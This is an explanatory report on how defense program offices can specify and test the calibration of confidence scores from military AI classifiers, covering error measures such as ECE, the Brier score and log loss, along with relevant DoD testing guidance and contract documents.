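# Writing calibration acceptance criteria into military AI requirements and contracts

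## What calibrated confidence means and what an acceptance criterion must contain

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. In a military system, the input might be a patch of infrared video or a radar return, and the classes might be tank, truck and decoy. Most current classifiers for such work are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers adjusted by training on labeled examples. With each label, the network usually outputs a confidence score, the probability from 0 to 1 that it assigns to that label. Operators and other software act on this score. Calibration is the agreement between confidence scores and the share of cases in which the label is right.

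A government program office that buys such a system can require good calibration, much as it can require a certain weight or range. To do so, it needs an acceptance criterion, the written condition that a delivered product must meet before the government accepts it. Calibration is harder to specify than weight because it is a property of many outputs taken together and it changes with the data used to measure it.

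### Where the score comes from

The last layer of a neural network produces one raw number per class, with no upper or lower limit. The standard softmax function exponentiates each raw number and divides it by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one. If the raw numbers for tank, truck and decoy are 3, 1 and 0, softmax turns them into about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the system reports "tank, 0.84". If a different training run had doubled all three raw numbers, the system would report "tank, 0.98" for the same image. The label and the ranking of the classes would stay the same. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) points out that such scores obey the basic rules of probability but are not guaranteed to be calibrated.

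A confidence score should therefore be judged by its track record. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) introduces calibration with an example of ten detections, each with a confidence score of 0.70, where the classifier is perfectly calibrated on that set if seven of the ten labels are right. The calibration gap is mean reported confidence minus observed accuracy. If only five labels are right, the gap is +0.20 and the classifier is overconfident. If nine are right, the gap is −0.20 and it is underconfident.

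A single detection cannot show whether a classifier's confidence is calibrated, because the label is either right or wrong and a score of 0.70 misses the outcome by either 0.30 or 0.70. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) traces calibration back to weather forecasting and quotes the British Met Office's explanation that an 80 percent chance of rain should come true on about 80 percent of a long run of such days. Ten detections are too few for this test, since a classifier that is right only half the time at a score of 0.70 would still get seven or more labels right in about one in six batches of ten.

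### Reading a reliability diagram

Analysts usually show calibration with a reliability diagram. The horizontal axis is the confidence score, and the vertical axis is the share of labels that turned out right. The analyst groups the cases into bins, such as all scores from 0.70 to 0.80, and plots one point per bin. A perfectly calibrated classifier has all its points on the diagonal from the lower left corner to the upper right. A point below the diagonal means the classifier is overconfident at that score, and a point above it means the classifier is underconfident.

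Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from 1920 that compares 123 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. Rain fell after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49 percent (53 percent), so that point sits above the line, which means the forecasts were too low. Rain fell after 7 of the 31 forecasts between 20 and 29 percent (23 percent), so that point sits almost on the line. The two highest bins hold one forecast each. It rained both times, so the diagram places both points at 100 percent, and they look as important as the point based on 31 forecasts. In many military uses the highest bin is the one that triggers action, and the diagram doesn't show whether that bin holds a few cases or thousands. A buyer who receives a reliability diagram should therefore ask for the number of cases behind every point.

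### Calibration is not accuracy

A classifier can be accurate and still report confidence that does not match its accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), the best-known demonstration of this, compared an older, small network called LeNet with a much deeper one called ResNet on a public collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet labeled about 72 percent of the test photographs correctly and the LeNet 55 percent, but the ResNet had the higher expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.165 compared with 0.049. ECE is the average size of the gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence bins, with each bin weighted by its number of cases. The ResNet's average confidence was far above its accuracy, while the LeNet's was close to its accuracy.

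The ResNet is better for a user who needs only labels, but its scores would mislead a user who acts on them. That user would do better with the weaker network's scores until somebody corrects the ResNet's. The correction can be simple. Guo and colleagues divided all the ResNet's raw outputs by a single number, fitted on separate data, and its ECE fell to 0.013. This recalibration, known as temperature scaling, changed no labels, so accuracy stayed the same, and checking an accuracy requirement would not have revealed the original fault or the repair.

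The same separation appears in language models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, and five of them had a worse Brier score (the mean squared difference between reported probabilities and what was true) than a random guesser who reports 25 percent on every four-way question.

### What research has found since 2017

A 2005 study, the standard reference before Guo and colleagues' work, found neural networks well calibrated on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues found newer, larger networks overconfident on most of the image and text collections they tried, with an ECE typically between 0.04 and 0.10. They suggested, without claiming proof, that once a large network labels nearly all its training examples correctly, training can reduce its penalty further only by pushing the scores up, which also raises the scores on new cases.

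A later study, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021), measured 180 image classifiers and found that the newest designs at the time were among the best calibrated, notably those without convolutions, the small sliding filters that earlier image networks relied on. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that still newer image networks tend to be underconfident rather than overconfident on familiar kinds of photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than an older design (86.2 percent against 81.8 percent) but had a higher ECE (0.094 against 0.038). On medical images, however, calibration error again rose with classification error.

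Papers from 2026 still report poor calibration. In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 2,000 recalibration experiments. They describe modern classifiers as often poorly calibrated and add that a classifier may be overconfident at some scores and underconfident at others. *MUSE* (2026), which presents a network for sensing with millimeter-wave radio signals, reports overconfidence on all four of its datasets before temperature scaling cut the ECE by 45 to 70 percent. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), recent models that answer questions about medical images started with a calibration error of around 0.2, and recalibration roughly halved it.

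A buyer therefore cannot infer the size or even the sign of the calibration gap from a network's design or age, and cannot safely assume that the developer has measured it. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) reviews recent detectors that find people in infrared video from drones, a task close to many military ones, and notes that their developers pursued accuracy but did not evaluate the reliability of the scores. The paper also disputes that recalibration is always enough, because its authors' earlier work traced the fault in such detectors to training itself.

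### Why a military buyer needs the number to be true

An operator who watches several video feeds cannot inspect every detection, so they look again at those with low scores and move on from those with high scores. Confident errors therefore go unchecked. There is some evidence that soldiers rely on such scores most when the target is hard to see. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) reports an experiment in which active-duty soldiers decided in virtual reality whether an approaching figure was friend or enemy. Without a threat estimate on the display, the soldiers were cautious about calling a clearly marked figure an enemy. When the display added a simulated threat probability, this caution disappeared for figures that started far away but remained for near ones. The researchers interpret this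 as greater trust in the display when the target is hard to see. The analysis covered only 29 soldiers and found little evidence that the display changed their error rate. Still, if the interpretation is correct, calibration matters more at long range than at short range, where soldiers trust their own view.

Software can also act without waiting for a person, for example by raising an alert or moving a camera whenever the score passes a set value. Silva Filho and colleagues show how to choose that value when the scores are calibrated. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the system should act from 0.80 upward. Of 100 detections scored at exactly 0.80, 80 should be correct. Acting on all of them produces 20 false alarms with a penalty of 4 each, and ignoring all of them produces 80 misses with a penalty of 1 each, so the total is 80 either way. If the classifier is overconfident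 and only 65 of the 100 are correct, the total penalty is 140 for acting and 65 for ignoring. The system should then ignore detections at that score, but under the same rule it would still act on them.

Fusion, the combination of reports from several sensors into one picture, also depends on confidence scores. Suppose a camera's classifier reports "drone, 0.90" and a radar's classifier reports "bird, 0.70" for the same object. A fusion program that takes both numbers at face value will favor the camera. If the camera's labels at 0.90 are right only 60 percent of the time, and the radar's score is calibrated, the program has favored the less reliable report and may have no way to detect the error. SAPIENT, an open standard that the British Ministry of Defence has adopted for counter-drone systems, lets sensors classify objects locally and send only short summaries onward, according to the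 government guidance *SAPIENT networked autonomous sensing*. NATO is adopting it as the basis for its own standard. Hydris, a program that can receive SAPIENT messages, filters detection reports by their confidence field. When the underlying evidence stays at the sensor, the receiving program relies on the score instead, and it can compare reports from different suppliers' sensors only if 0.90 means the same thing for each.

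### The parts of a testable criterion

The simplest way to ask for all this is to write "the system shall provide calibrated confidence". Under a strict reading, no product could pass. Guo and colleagues note that perfect calibration is impossible in practice, and Lane adds that even a perfectly calibrated classifier can show some error on a finite test set by chance. Under a loose reading no product could fail, because the contractor could choose the measure, the imagery and the limit after seeing the results. A criterion that both sides can test has to fix seven things in advance:

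- The quantity measured. Lane counts 82 calibration metrics, and Berta and colleagues observe that two papers can evaluate the same recalibration method and reach contradictory conclusions. The criterion should name one measure and the labels and scores to which it applies.
- The operating conditions: sensor, range, viewing angle, weather, terrain and target mix. Detector calibration often breaks on unfamiliar imagery, and the error can vary by class, object size or region, according to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026). Recalibration does not remove this dependence. In one of the networks that Hekler and colleagues tested, temperature scaling fitted on clean photographs made the ECE 0.034 worse on the most heavily corrupted ones.
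- The data. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, found that networks are typically almost perfectly calibrated on their own training examples and that the error appears on new ones. The test therefore needs labeled data that the developer has never seen.
- The sample size, counted within each group of cases that the criterion covers. A large total can hide a handful of cases in the group that matters.
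- The limit, or tolerance: the largest calibration gap that the contract allows, with a statement of whether it applies to underconfidence as well as overconfidence.
- The decision rule, which turns a measured gap into a pass or a fail and says which side bears the risk of an unlucky sample.
- The consequence of failure, such as rejection, a lower price, or recalibration followed by a second test on fresh data. Without one, a failed test gives the government information and no remedy.

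A version with all seven parts might read as follows. The wording and the limits are made up for illustration.

> The calibration gap shall lie between −0.05 and +0.05 for detections that the system labels "military truck" with a confidence score from 0.90 to 1.00, using the daylight camera in clear weather at ranges of 2 to 5 kilometers. The Government will measure the gap on at least 1,000 such detections, from imagery that the Contractor has not seen. The system passes if the 95 percent statistical interval around the measured gap lies wholly within these limits. If the system fails, the Government will withhold acceptance, and the Contractor may recalibrate once and repeat the test on new imagery.

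The statistical interval is the range of true gaps that are plausible given the sample size. Suppose a product reports a mean confidence of 0.96 on 1,000 such detections and 930 labels are right. The measured gap is 0.03 and the interval runs from about 0.014 to 0.046, so the product passes because the whole interval is below the limit of 0.05. A second product with the same mean confidence gets 915 right. Its measured gap of 0.045 is also below the limit, but it fails because its interval extends to about 0.062. If the clause had given only the limit, the contractor could have argued that the second product met it.

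## What defense policy asks for and where a calibration requirement would go

A program office that wants a calibration clause has to set its own limit. The Department of Defense requires performance metrics for the AI it buys but leaves much of the choice to each program, and the metrics it names do not use the confidence score.

### What the testing texts contain

The text that deals with calibration most directly is only advisory. In May 2024 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central office for AI, announced four testing frameworks, covering models, human users, integration with other equipment, and operational use (CDAO, 2024). Under the model framework, dated April 2024, testers should consider whether a model's estimated uncertainty is "properly calibrated". The framework sets no threshold for proper calibration and is explicitly non-binding.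 A contractor whose model produced badly calibrated scores would therefore not be in breach unless the program office had written its own calibration requirement into the contract.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) carries more weight because it sets duties for the department's own components. It governs operational testing, in which an independent test organization tries a system under realistic conditions, and live fire testing, which assesses survivability and lethality. It concentrates on supervised learning, which means training models on labeled examples, so it covers the classifiers discussed here. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature.

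The manual requires each program's test strategy to include metrics "such as accuracy, precision, and recall". For a classifier that looks for tanks, precision is the share of objects labeled "tank" that are tanks, and recall is the share of actual tanks that the classifier finds. The strategy must also explain how the program will derive further metrics to suit its own system and mission. The manual never mentions calibration. It lists "confidence" among the things for testers to evaluate, but the word there refers to the user's confidence in the system. The provision on further metrics still gives a program office enough authority to add the calibration gap.

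The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is for government teams that test a system while the contractor is still building it. Its section on classification metrics starts from four outcomes: true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. It notes that "these outcomes are typically all that will be measured" and derives from them accuracy, precision, recall and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number. It also describes weaknesses of these metrics. A model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack would be almost perfectly accurate but useless. The F1 score gives precision and recall equal weight, although few commanders would consider them equally important.

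None of these metrics would reveal false confidence, because they are calculated from counts of right and wrong labels and don't use the confidence scores. If two products each label 1,000 objects "military truck" and 900 of each product's labels are correct, both have a precision of 0.90, even if one reports a mean confidence of 0.90 and the other 0.99.

The guidebook also covers the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. An analyst can draw the curve by moving a threshold across the confidence scores, but it depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged.

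One measure in the guidebook, cross-entropy loss, does respond to the size of the scores: it penalizes a wrong label more heavily the more confident the classifier was. The guidebook lists it among metrics for models that predict numerical values, and elsewhere calls it a standard developer metric that will almost never be the ideal training target for a mission.

The guidebook uses "calibrated" to describe a soldier's trust, which is properly calibrated when reliance on the system matches the system's performance. Calibrated confidence is a different property. An operator who has learned that a displayed 0.95 means about 0.80 may rely on the system to the right degree even though the score is wrong. A new operator, or a fusion program that receives the same score, has no such experience. Surveys and behavioral tests of trust therefore cannot replace a check of the scores. A calibration requirement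 would fit better under a recommendation that the guidebook takes from CDAO's framework on human users: testers should compare the accuracy and uncertainty of the system's information with what soldiers need across operational conditions.

### The chain of documents

A defense purchase involves a series of documents, from a broad statement of need to the terms on which the government takes delivery. The table shows what each document determines and what it could include about calibration. The entries in the last column are made up for illustration.

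| Document | What it settles | Possible content on calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Capability requirement | What the force must be able to do | Operators can identify vehicles at 2 to 5 kilometers and know which identifications need a second look |
| System specification | How well the product must perform | The largest calibration gap for a stated class, operating condition and confidence band |
| Statement of work | What work the contractor must do | Measure calibration during development and after every change to the model |
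| Data deliverables | What records the contractor must hand over | The label, confidence score and software version for every detection in a test |
| Test strategy | How the government will test, and with what resources | The source of the test data, the number of cases, and the staff and range time |
| Acceptance terms | When the government takes the product, and what happens if it fails | The pass or fail rule and the remedy |

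The specification, statement of work, list of data deliverables and acceptance terms are all part of the contract. The capability requirement and test strategy are government planning documents and do not by themselves oblige the contractor to do anything. A program office that puts its pass or fail rule only in the test strategy may be unable to enforce it, so the rule also has to appear in the contract, in the same words.

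Operational testing does not fill this gap. Operational testers evaluate whether a system is effective and suitable in realistic use and report to the officials who decide on production and fielding, but they do not accept deliveries. The government can therefore accept a product that meets its contract and later receive a poor operational evaluation of it. If nobody measures calibration before the operational test, the program office may discover the fault after it has paid for the product and has no claim against the contractor.

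### Why the limit belongs in the specification

The Department of Defense guidebook says that whether to use AI, and what kind, are "design engineering choices, not system requirements". A force may require a vehicle that navigates by itself, and AI is one way to build it. The guidebook treats some capabilities that currently depend on AI, such as rapid automated translation, as exceptions. It also notes that design changes during prototyping may alter how a system uses AI, or whether it does at all.

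A capability requirement for "a neural network with an expected calibration error below 0.05" would commit the force to a technology before anyone had compared the alternatives. The specification is a better place for the calibration limit because it describes the product that the government has decided to buy. Even there, the limit can cover any probability that the system reports with a label, so that it would still apply if the contractor replaced the neural network with another method.

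The specification is also easier to change. The guidebook says to expect technical specifications to change as developers build and test successive versions, while the most important performance parameters stay fixed. If early trials show that operators act on scores above 0.85 instead of 0.90, the program office can move the confidence band in the specification without revising the statement of what the force needs.

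When other systems use the score, there is a case for stating the need at a higher level, in the capability requirement. According to the guidebook, interoperability usually depends on interfaces, and AI makes little difference to it except where AI controls the content or timing of critical information exchanges, which then need additional assurance. A sensor that sends only labels and scores to a fusion program arguably falls under this exception. The capability requirement could then call for reports that other systems can combine and weigh, without mentioning AI, and leave the numerical limit to the specification.

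### Deriving the limit from the mission

According to the Department of Defense guidebook, a common failure in machine learning projects is to set model specifications or contractor incentives that do not serve the mission. A calibration limit copied from a research paper would be an example. The program office should instead derive the limit from the decision that the score supports.

Suppose operators will not recheck any detection scored 0.90 or higher, and the mission can tolerate at most 10 wrong labels in every 100 such detections. Accuracy in this band must then be at least 0.90, so if the mean score is 0.95, the largest acceptable calibration gap (mean score minus accuracy) is +0.05. But if the delivered product's scores cluster near the bottom of the band, with a mean of 0.92, a gap of +0.05 would mean an accuracy of 0.87. The product would meet the calibration limit but get 13 labels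 wrong in every 100, more than the mission can tolerate. The specification therefore needs a minimum accuracy for the band as well as the calibration limit, which is still necessary because fusion programs also use the score.

Other terms of the contract can work against the limit. The guidebook describes a hypothetical detector that samples the air for chemical agents. If the contract rewards only the detection of attacks, the developer will penalize missed attacks heavily in training, and false alarms may rise until the system is unusable. Such a penalty would also distort the scores. Suppose the developer counts each missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm during training. Under the usual training methods, a sample with a true probability *p* of containing an agent will tend to receive a score of 10*p* / (10*p* + 1 − *p*), so a true probability of 0.10 produces a score of about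 0.53. A program office that offers this incentive and also requires calibrated scores is making conflicting demands, unless the developer corrects the scores afterwards. It is usually better to train for calibrated probabilities and account for the harm of a missed attack when setting the alarm threshold.

Comparison with human performance is a poor way to set a limit. The guidebook warns against requirements such as "detects targets as well as humans" because they don't specify whether the standard is the best human or the average one, or whether it refers to peak or typical performance. A requirement for scores "as reliable as an experienced operator's judgment" would have the same problem, and would also require the government to measure the calibration of its operators, which differs between operators and from day to day.

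### When to fix the number

The guidebook gives a reason not to write the limit too early. Developers of machine learning systems train a series of models before they find a satisfactory one, and evaluation criteria set too soon can interfere with this process. For early exploration, the guidebook favors flexible contracts over precise performance standards. A calibration limit set before anyone has seen a prototype could be unattainable in fog or too loose to be useful in clear weather.

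The opposite risk is that the government waits to set the limit until it has chosen a contractor. It then has to negotiate with the one company that knows how the product performs, and no competitor can offer a better figure. An early prototype contract can instead require the contractor to report confidence scores and measure the calibration gap in stated bands and conditions, without having to meet a limit. The program office can then use the results to set the limit before it asks for bids on full development.

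In the major acquisition process that the guidebook describes, a natural point to add a calibration limit is the review of the request for proposals for engineering and manufacturing development, which follows a phase for maturing technology. As part of that decision, officials also record the criteria, including test results, for approving initial production. A limit that is ready by then can appear in both the request for proposals and the production criteria. Programs on the faster software pathway have no such single point, so they need the limit before the first release that operators will rely on.

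### What testers should ask the contract to secure

Under the Department of Defense manual, operational and live fire testers work with the program manager to shape the contract. They should seek access to:

- the developer's computing environment, training and validation data, trained models and training methods, in enough detail to evaluate the developer's own performance results;
- documents that support claims about system safety, about the software and hardware, and about mission performance;
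- software emulations of the system, and the documents that define its interfaces.

The manual also assigns a working-level test team, which must include AI experts, to help determine the performance metrics and to inform requirements, requests for proposals and contracts. This team is the natural place to raise calibration.

Standard contract language may not provide this access. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that default wording on "data" may leave out the data used to train and test a model, and default wording on "software" may leave out the model itself. Federal procurement rules also presume that the government will generally not pay for data. Testers get diagnostic instruments, which record how a system reaches its outputs, only if the contract calls for them. In some systems the government cannot query the model separately from the rest of the product.

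A calibration test needs only a few items on the manual's list. Testers can compute the calibration gap from the label and confidence score the network gives each object and the object's true identity, without seeing the network's parameters or training data. The contractor can supply these records without revealing how the model works, so they should be cheaper and easier to negotiate than access to the model. The guidebook suggests inviting bids at several levels of data sharing, and even the lowest level could include complete score records.

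The records do have to be complete. Some products show operators only "high" or "low", or discard detections below a cutoff. Testers need the underlying scores to check a band, so the contract has to require a log of them. The log should also come from the version that will go into service. Developers often compress or convert a model to run on smaller hardware. Compression can shift the scores even if it changes few labels, and the manual makes the effects of compression and conversion part of the evaluation.

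After a failure, access to the model and its training data helps the government determine whether recalibration will fix the fault or the contractor has to retrain. The manual also requires independent test data that developers have not seen, and a test strategy that lists the metrics testers will re-evaluate as a fielded system changes. If calibration is not on that list, a retrained model could enter service based on its accuracy alone.

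### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Much of the policy around these texts has changed since they were published. The guidebook's requirements chapter follows the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), through which the Joint Staff reviewed what the services wanted to buy. In August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to dismantle JCIDS and gave the services more control over their requirements. A program office should therefore follow its service's current process instead of the chapter's list of mandatory parameters, none of which concerned confidence scores. The argument that AI is a design choice still holds because it does not depend on JCIDS.

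In May 2025 Hegseth also cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which had issued the manual, to fewer than 50 people. A smaller office is less able to notice when a test strategy omits calibration. The department's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 then created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The board could relax the department's internal test procedures, but a calibration limit in a signed contract would still bind the contractor until the contract was modified. By contrast, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 promotes common standards by directing the department to form a team that will develop a shared framework for assessing AI models.

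The pressure for speed continued in June 2026, when President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In July, Hegseth ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned systems, according to *Under new management* (Williams 2026), so some drone programs may answer to new officials. Pentagon guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on September 8 (Harper 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). If new software versions arrive more often, a calibration limit that covers only the first delivery will soon be out of date.

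Classifiers in weapons may also fall under DoD Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons. The January 2023 text requires senior officials to review such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Officials consider the adequacy of testing in both reviews, and calibration results could form part of that evidence. The directive's definitions determine which systems need the reviews, but those definitions are in dispute. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that they need an update and that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. A solicitation that relies on the directive or the manual should cite it by date, and the program office should check the department's Directives Division website for later changes before releasing the solicitation.

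## How the choice of error measure changes what is being required

The same test results can pass under one formula for calibration error and fail under another, so the choice of formula is part of the requirement.

Suppose a program office tests two classifiers on 1,000 images, half of which show tanks. Each reports the probability that an image shows a tank. Classifier A reports 0.50 for every image. Classifier B reports 0.95 for 500 images, of which 450 show tanks, and 0.05 for the other 500, of which 50 show tanks. B is somewhat overconfident, because its scores imply 95 percent accuracy and it is right 90 percent of the time. A is useless to an operator, because it gives the same score to images with and without tanks. A nevertheless scores better than B on the most widely used measure of calibration.

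### Errors measured over bins

To compute ECE, the tester sorts the cases into bins by score. In each bin, *n* is the number of cases, *c* is the mean score, and *a* is the share of cases in which the scored statement was true (here, that the image shows a tank). With *N* cases in total:

ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |*c* − *a*|, summed over the bins

All of A's scores fall into one bin, where *c* and *a* are both 0.50, so its ECE is 0. B's scores fall into two bins, each with a gap of 0.05, so its ECE is 0.05. If a contract's only requirement were an ECE of at most 0.03, A would pass and B would fail. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a recalibration method, notes more generally that a classifier can achieve a perfect ECE by ignoring its input and always reporting the overall class proportions.

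The contract has to specify the bins, because they can greatly change the result. Suppose a classifier reports 0.82 for 100 images and is right on 92 of them, and reports 0.88 for another 100 and is right on 78. With a single bin from 0.80 to 0.90, the mean score and the accuracy are both 0.85, so the ECE is 0. Splitting that bin at 0.85 raises the ECE to 0.10. There is no standard number of bins. *JUCAL* uses 15, while *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), a study of 3D object detectors, uses 25.

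Bins can have equal widths or equal numbers of cases. According to Lane, equal-count bins estimate the error with less bias, but they can become very wide where scores are sparse. They also have a drawback for contracts because their edges depend on the scores, so the tester would measure two competing products over different bins. If operators act on scores from 0.90 upward, the program office should put a fixed edge at 0.90 and state which bin includes a score of exactly 0.90.

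The contract must also specify the norm, which is the rule for combining the gaps. Suppose half the cases have a gap of 0 and half have a gap of 0.10. The plain average is 0.05. Squaring the gaps, averaging them and taking the square root gives about 0.07. Maximum calibration error, the largest |*c* − *a*| in any bin, is 0.10.

Maximum calibration error can depend on a single case. If a bin holds only one case, a wrong label with a score of 0.95, the maximum error is at least 0.95, however good the other bins are. For this reason *h-calibration* (2025), which compares recalibration methods on many measures, leaves out maximum error. Lane suggests that the measure may suit safety-critical uses, and it seems attractive for weapons and other dangerous systems, but a contract that uses it needs a minimum number of cases per bin and a rule for bins that fall short.

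Lane also describes measures that avoid bins. In one, the tester sorts the cases by score, keeps a running total of outcomes minus scores, and divides the total's largest distance from zero by the number of cases. Lane points out that having no arbitrary settings helps when a measure is used to show compliance with a regulation. The same advantage would apply to a contract, but a program office cannot reuse an ECE limit for this measure, because the two can differ widely. B's value is about 0.025, half its ECE.

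### Which probabilities the measure covers

With more than two classes, a calibration measure may cover one of the classifier's probabilities or all of them.

Top-label error is the ECE of the confidence score alone. Here *c* is the mean confidence score in a bin and *a* is the accuracy in that bin. Research papers that report an ECE for a classifier with many classes usually report this one. The contract needs to add rules for ties and for when the system abstains.

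Class-wise error treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The tester computes an ECE for the probability of "tank" over all images, including those that the system labels as something else, then does the same for "truck" and "decoy", and averages the results:

Class-wise error = (ECE of class 1 + … + ECE of class *K*) / *K*

This version gives every class equal weight. Other versions weight classes by frequency or by importance to the user. *h-calibration* lists both an average and a total over classes. With 20 classes, the total is 20 times the average. A contract therefore has to state the weights and whether the limit applies to the average, the total or each class separately.

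Full multiclass calibration requires the whole set of probabilities to be right at once. Of all the images scored 0.7 tank, 0.2 truck and 0.1 decoy, 70 percent must be tanks, 20 percent trucks and 10 percent decoys. In symbols, if *s* is the list of scores, then

*P*(true class is *j*, given *s*) = *s*ⱼ for every class *j*

To test full calibration, the tester would have to group images with similar lists of class probabilities, so the contract would need to define the groups and a distance between two lists. The number of groups quickly becomes impractical as classes are added. If the tester rounds every probability to the nearest tenth and the total must be 1, there are 66 possible lists for three classes and 92,378 for ten. Testing for full calibration is therefore realistic only for systems with very few classes.

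The choice of error measure can decide whether a classifier passes. In an example from Silva Filho and colleagues, with 30 predictions in three classes sorted into five bins of equal width, the top-label error is 0.212 and the class-wise error is 0.179. The classifier would therefore fail a limit of 0.20 on top-label error but meet the same limit on class-wise error. The order reverses for maximum error, which is 0.30 for the top label and 0.48 class-wise.

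Meeting one of these conditions does not guarantee the other. In another of their examples, with 40 cases, the probabilities for every class are perfectly calibrated, yet the labels the classifier reports with a confidence of 0.40 are right only 35 percent of the time. Conversely, if "tank, 0.80" is right 70 percent of the time and "truck, 0.80" is right 90 percent of the time, the two errors cancel out when there are equal numbers of each, and the top-label error is zero.

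Rare classes are a further problem because all these measures use absolute differences. Matsubara, Tax and colleagues (2023), in *TCE*, compare a class that occurs 50 percent of the time and receives a score of 0.49 with a class that occurs 1 percent of the time and receives a score of 0.0001. Both gaps are about 0.01, but the second score is too low by a factor of 100. If the rare class is a surface-to-air missile launcher, a tolerance of 0.05 would allow the system to dismiss nearly every launcher. For such a class, the program office could instead limit the ratio of expected to actual cases, which the tester calculates by adding up the probabilities the system gave to "launcher" and dividing by the number of launchers in the images.

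### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score needs no bins. For a two-class problem, *p* is the reported probability of a tank, and *y* is 1 if the image shows a tank and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (1 / *N*) × Σ (*p* − *y*)², summed over the images

A is off by 0.5 on every image, so its mean squared error is 0.25. B is off by 0.05 on 900 images and by 0.95 on the other 100, so its mean squared error is 0.9 × 0.0025 + 0.1 × 0.9025 = 0.0925.

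Log loss uses *q*, the probability that the classifier gave to the class that turned out to be true:

Log loss = −(1 / *N*) × Σ ln *q*, summed over the images

Both are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the lowest average penalty only by reporting the true probability. If 90 percent of a certain kind of image show tanks, a score of 0.90 for all of them gives a lower average penalty than 0.85 or 0.95. ECE lacks this property, as A's result shows.

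The table compares A and B with two variants of B that make the same decisions, one with perfectly calibrated scores and one with scores that are always close to certainty.

| Classifier | Scores reported | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.2500 | 0.693 |
| B, recalibrated | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.0925 | 0.346 |
| B, near certain | 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.0998 | 0.692 |

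Both scores put B far ahead of A, but the Brier score barely changes when B becomes overconfident. The reason becomes clear when the score is split into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between score and outcome, Σ (*n* / *N*) × (*c* − *a*)², summed over groups of images with the same score. Here *n* is the number of images in the group, *N* is the number in the whole test, *c* is the group's score, and *a* is its share of tanks. A lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution is Σ (*n* / *N*) × (*a* − *m*)², where *m* is the share of tanks in the whole test. It measures how far the classifier separates images likely to show tanks from the rest. Uncertainty is *m* × (1 − *m*), which depends only on the test images.

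For B, reliability is 0.05² = 0.0025, resolution is 0.40² = 0.16 and uncertainty is 0.25, so its Brier score is 0.0025 − 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.0925. A has the same uncertainty but zero reliability and resolution, so its score is 0.25. B's five points of overconfidence add only 0.0025 to its score. Under a contract whose only condition was a Brier limit of 0.10, even the near-certain version of B would pass, although it is wrong on one image in ten. A perfectly calibrated classifier that was right 85 percent of the time would fail, because its score is 0.1275.

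Lane warns that splitting the Brier score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty is useful only if several cases share the same score, which seldom happens with neural networks. When every score is different, each group of cases with the same score holds one image, resolution equals uncertainty, and reliability equals the whole Brier score. A limit on reliability alone then has the same effect as a limit on the Brier score. The tester can restore the groups by sorting scores into bins, but then the contract has to define the bins, and the three terms no longer combine to give exactly the Brier score.

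Because of the uncertainty term, a Brier limit also depends on the target mix. If only 5 percent of the images show tanks, a classifier that always reports 0.05 has a Brier score of 0.0475, about half of B's score on the balanced set. One remedy is to divide the Brier score by the uncertainty term. A classifier that always reports the overall share of tanks then scores 1, whatever the mix, and B scores 0.37.

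With more than two classes, the contract must also specify which version of the Brier score it uses. Brier's original version adds up the squared differences over all the classes and runs from 0 to 2. Silva Filho and colleagues use this version but note that many people now use the name for half that amount. Lane divides the sum by the number of classes. An uninformative classifier that assigns a probability of 0.10 to each of ten classes, whatever the input, scores 0.90 in the original version, 0.45 when halved and 0.09 when divided by ten. It would pass a limit of 0.10 under Lane's convention.

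Log loss penalizes false certainty much more heavily. The near-certain version of B does almost as badly as A, and a single probability of exactly 0 for the true class makes the log loss infinite. Testers usually avoid this by replacing zeros with a small number, and the contract has to specify that number. In a test of 1,000 images, one such image adds 0.007 to the log loss if the replacement is 0.001, and 0.035 if it is 10⁻¹⁵. The difference is larger than the 0.021 that B's overconfidence adds. A mislabeled test image can raise the log loss in the same way. The contract should also specify the base of the logarithm, since B's log loss is 0.35 with natural logarithms and 0.50 with base 2.

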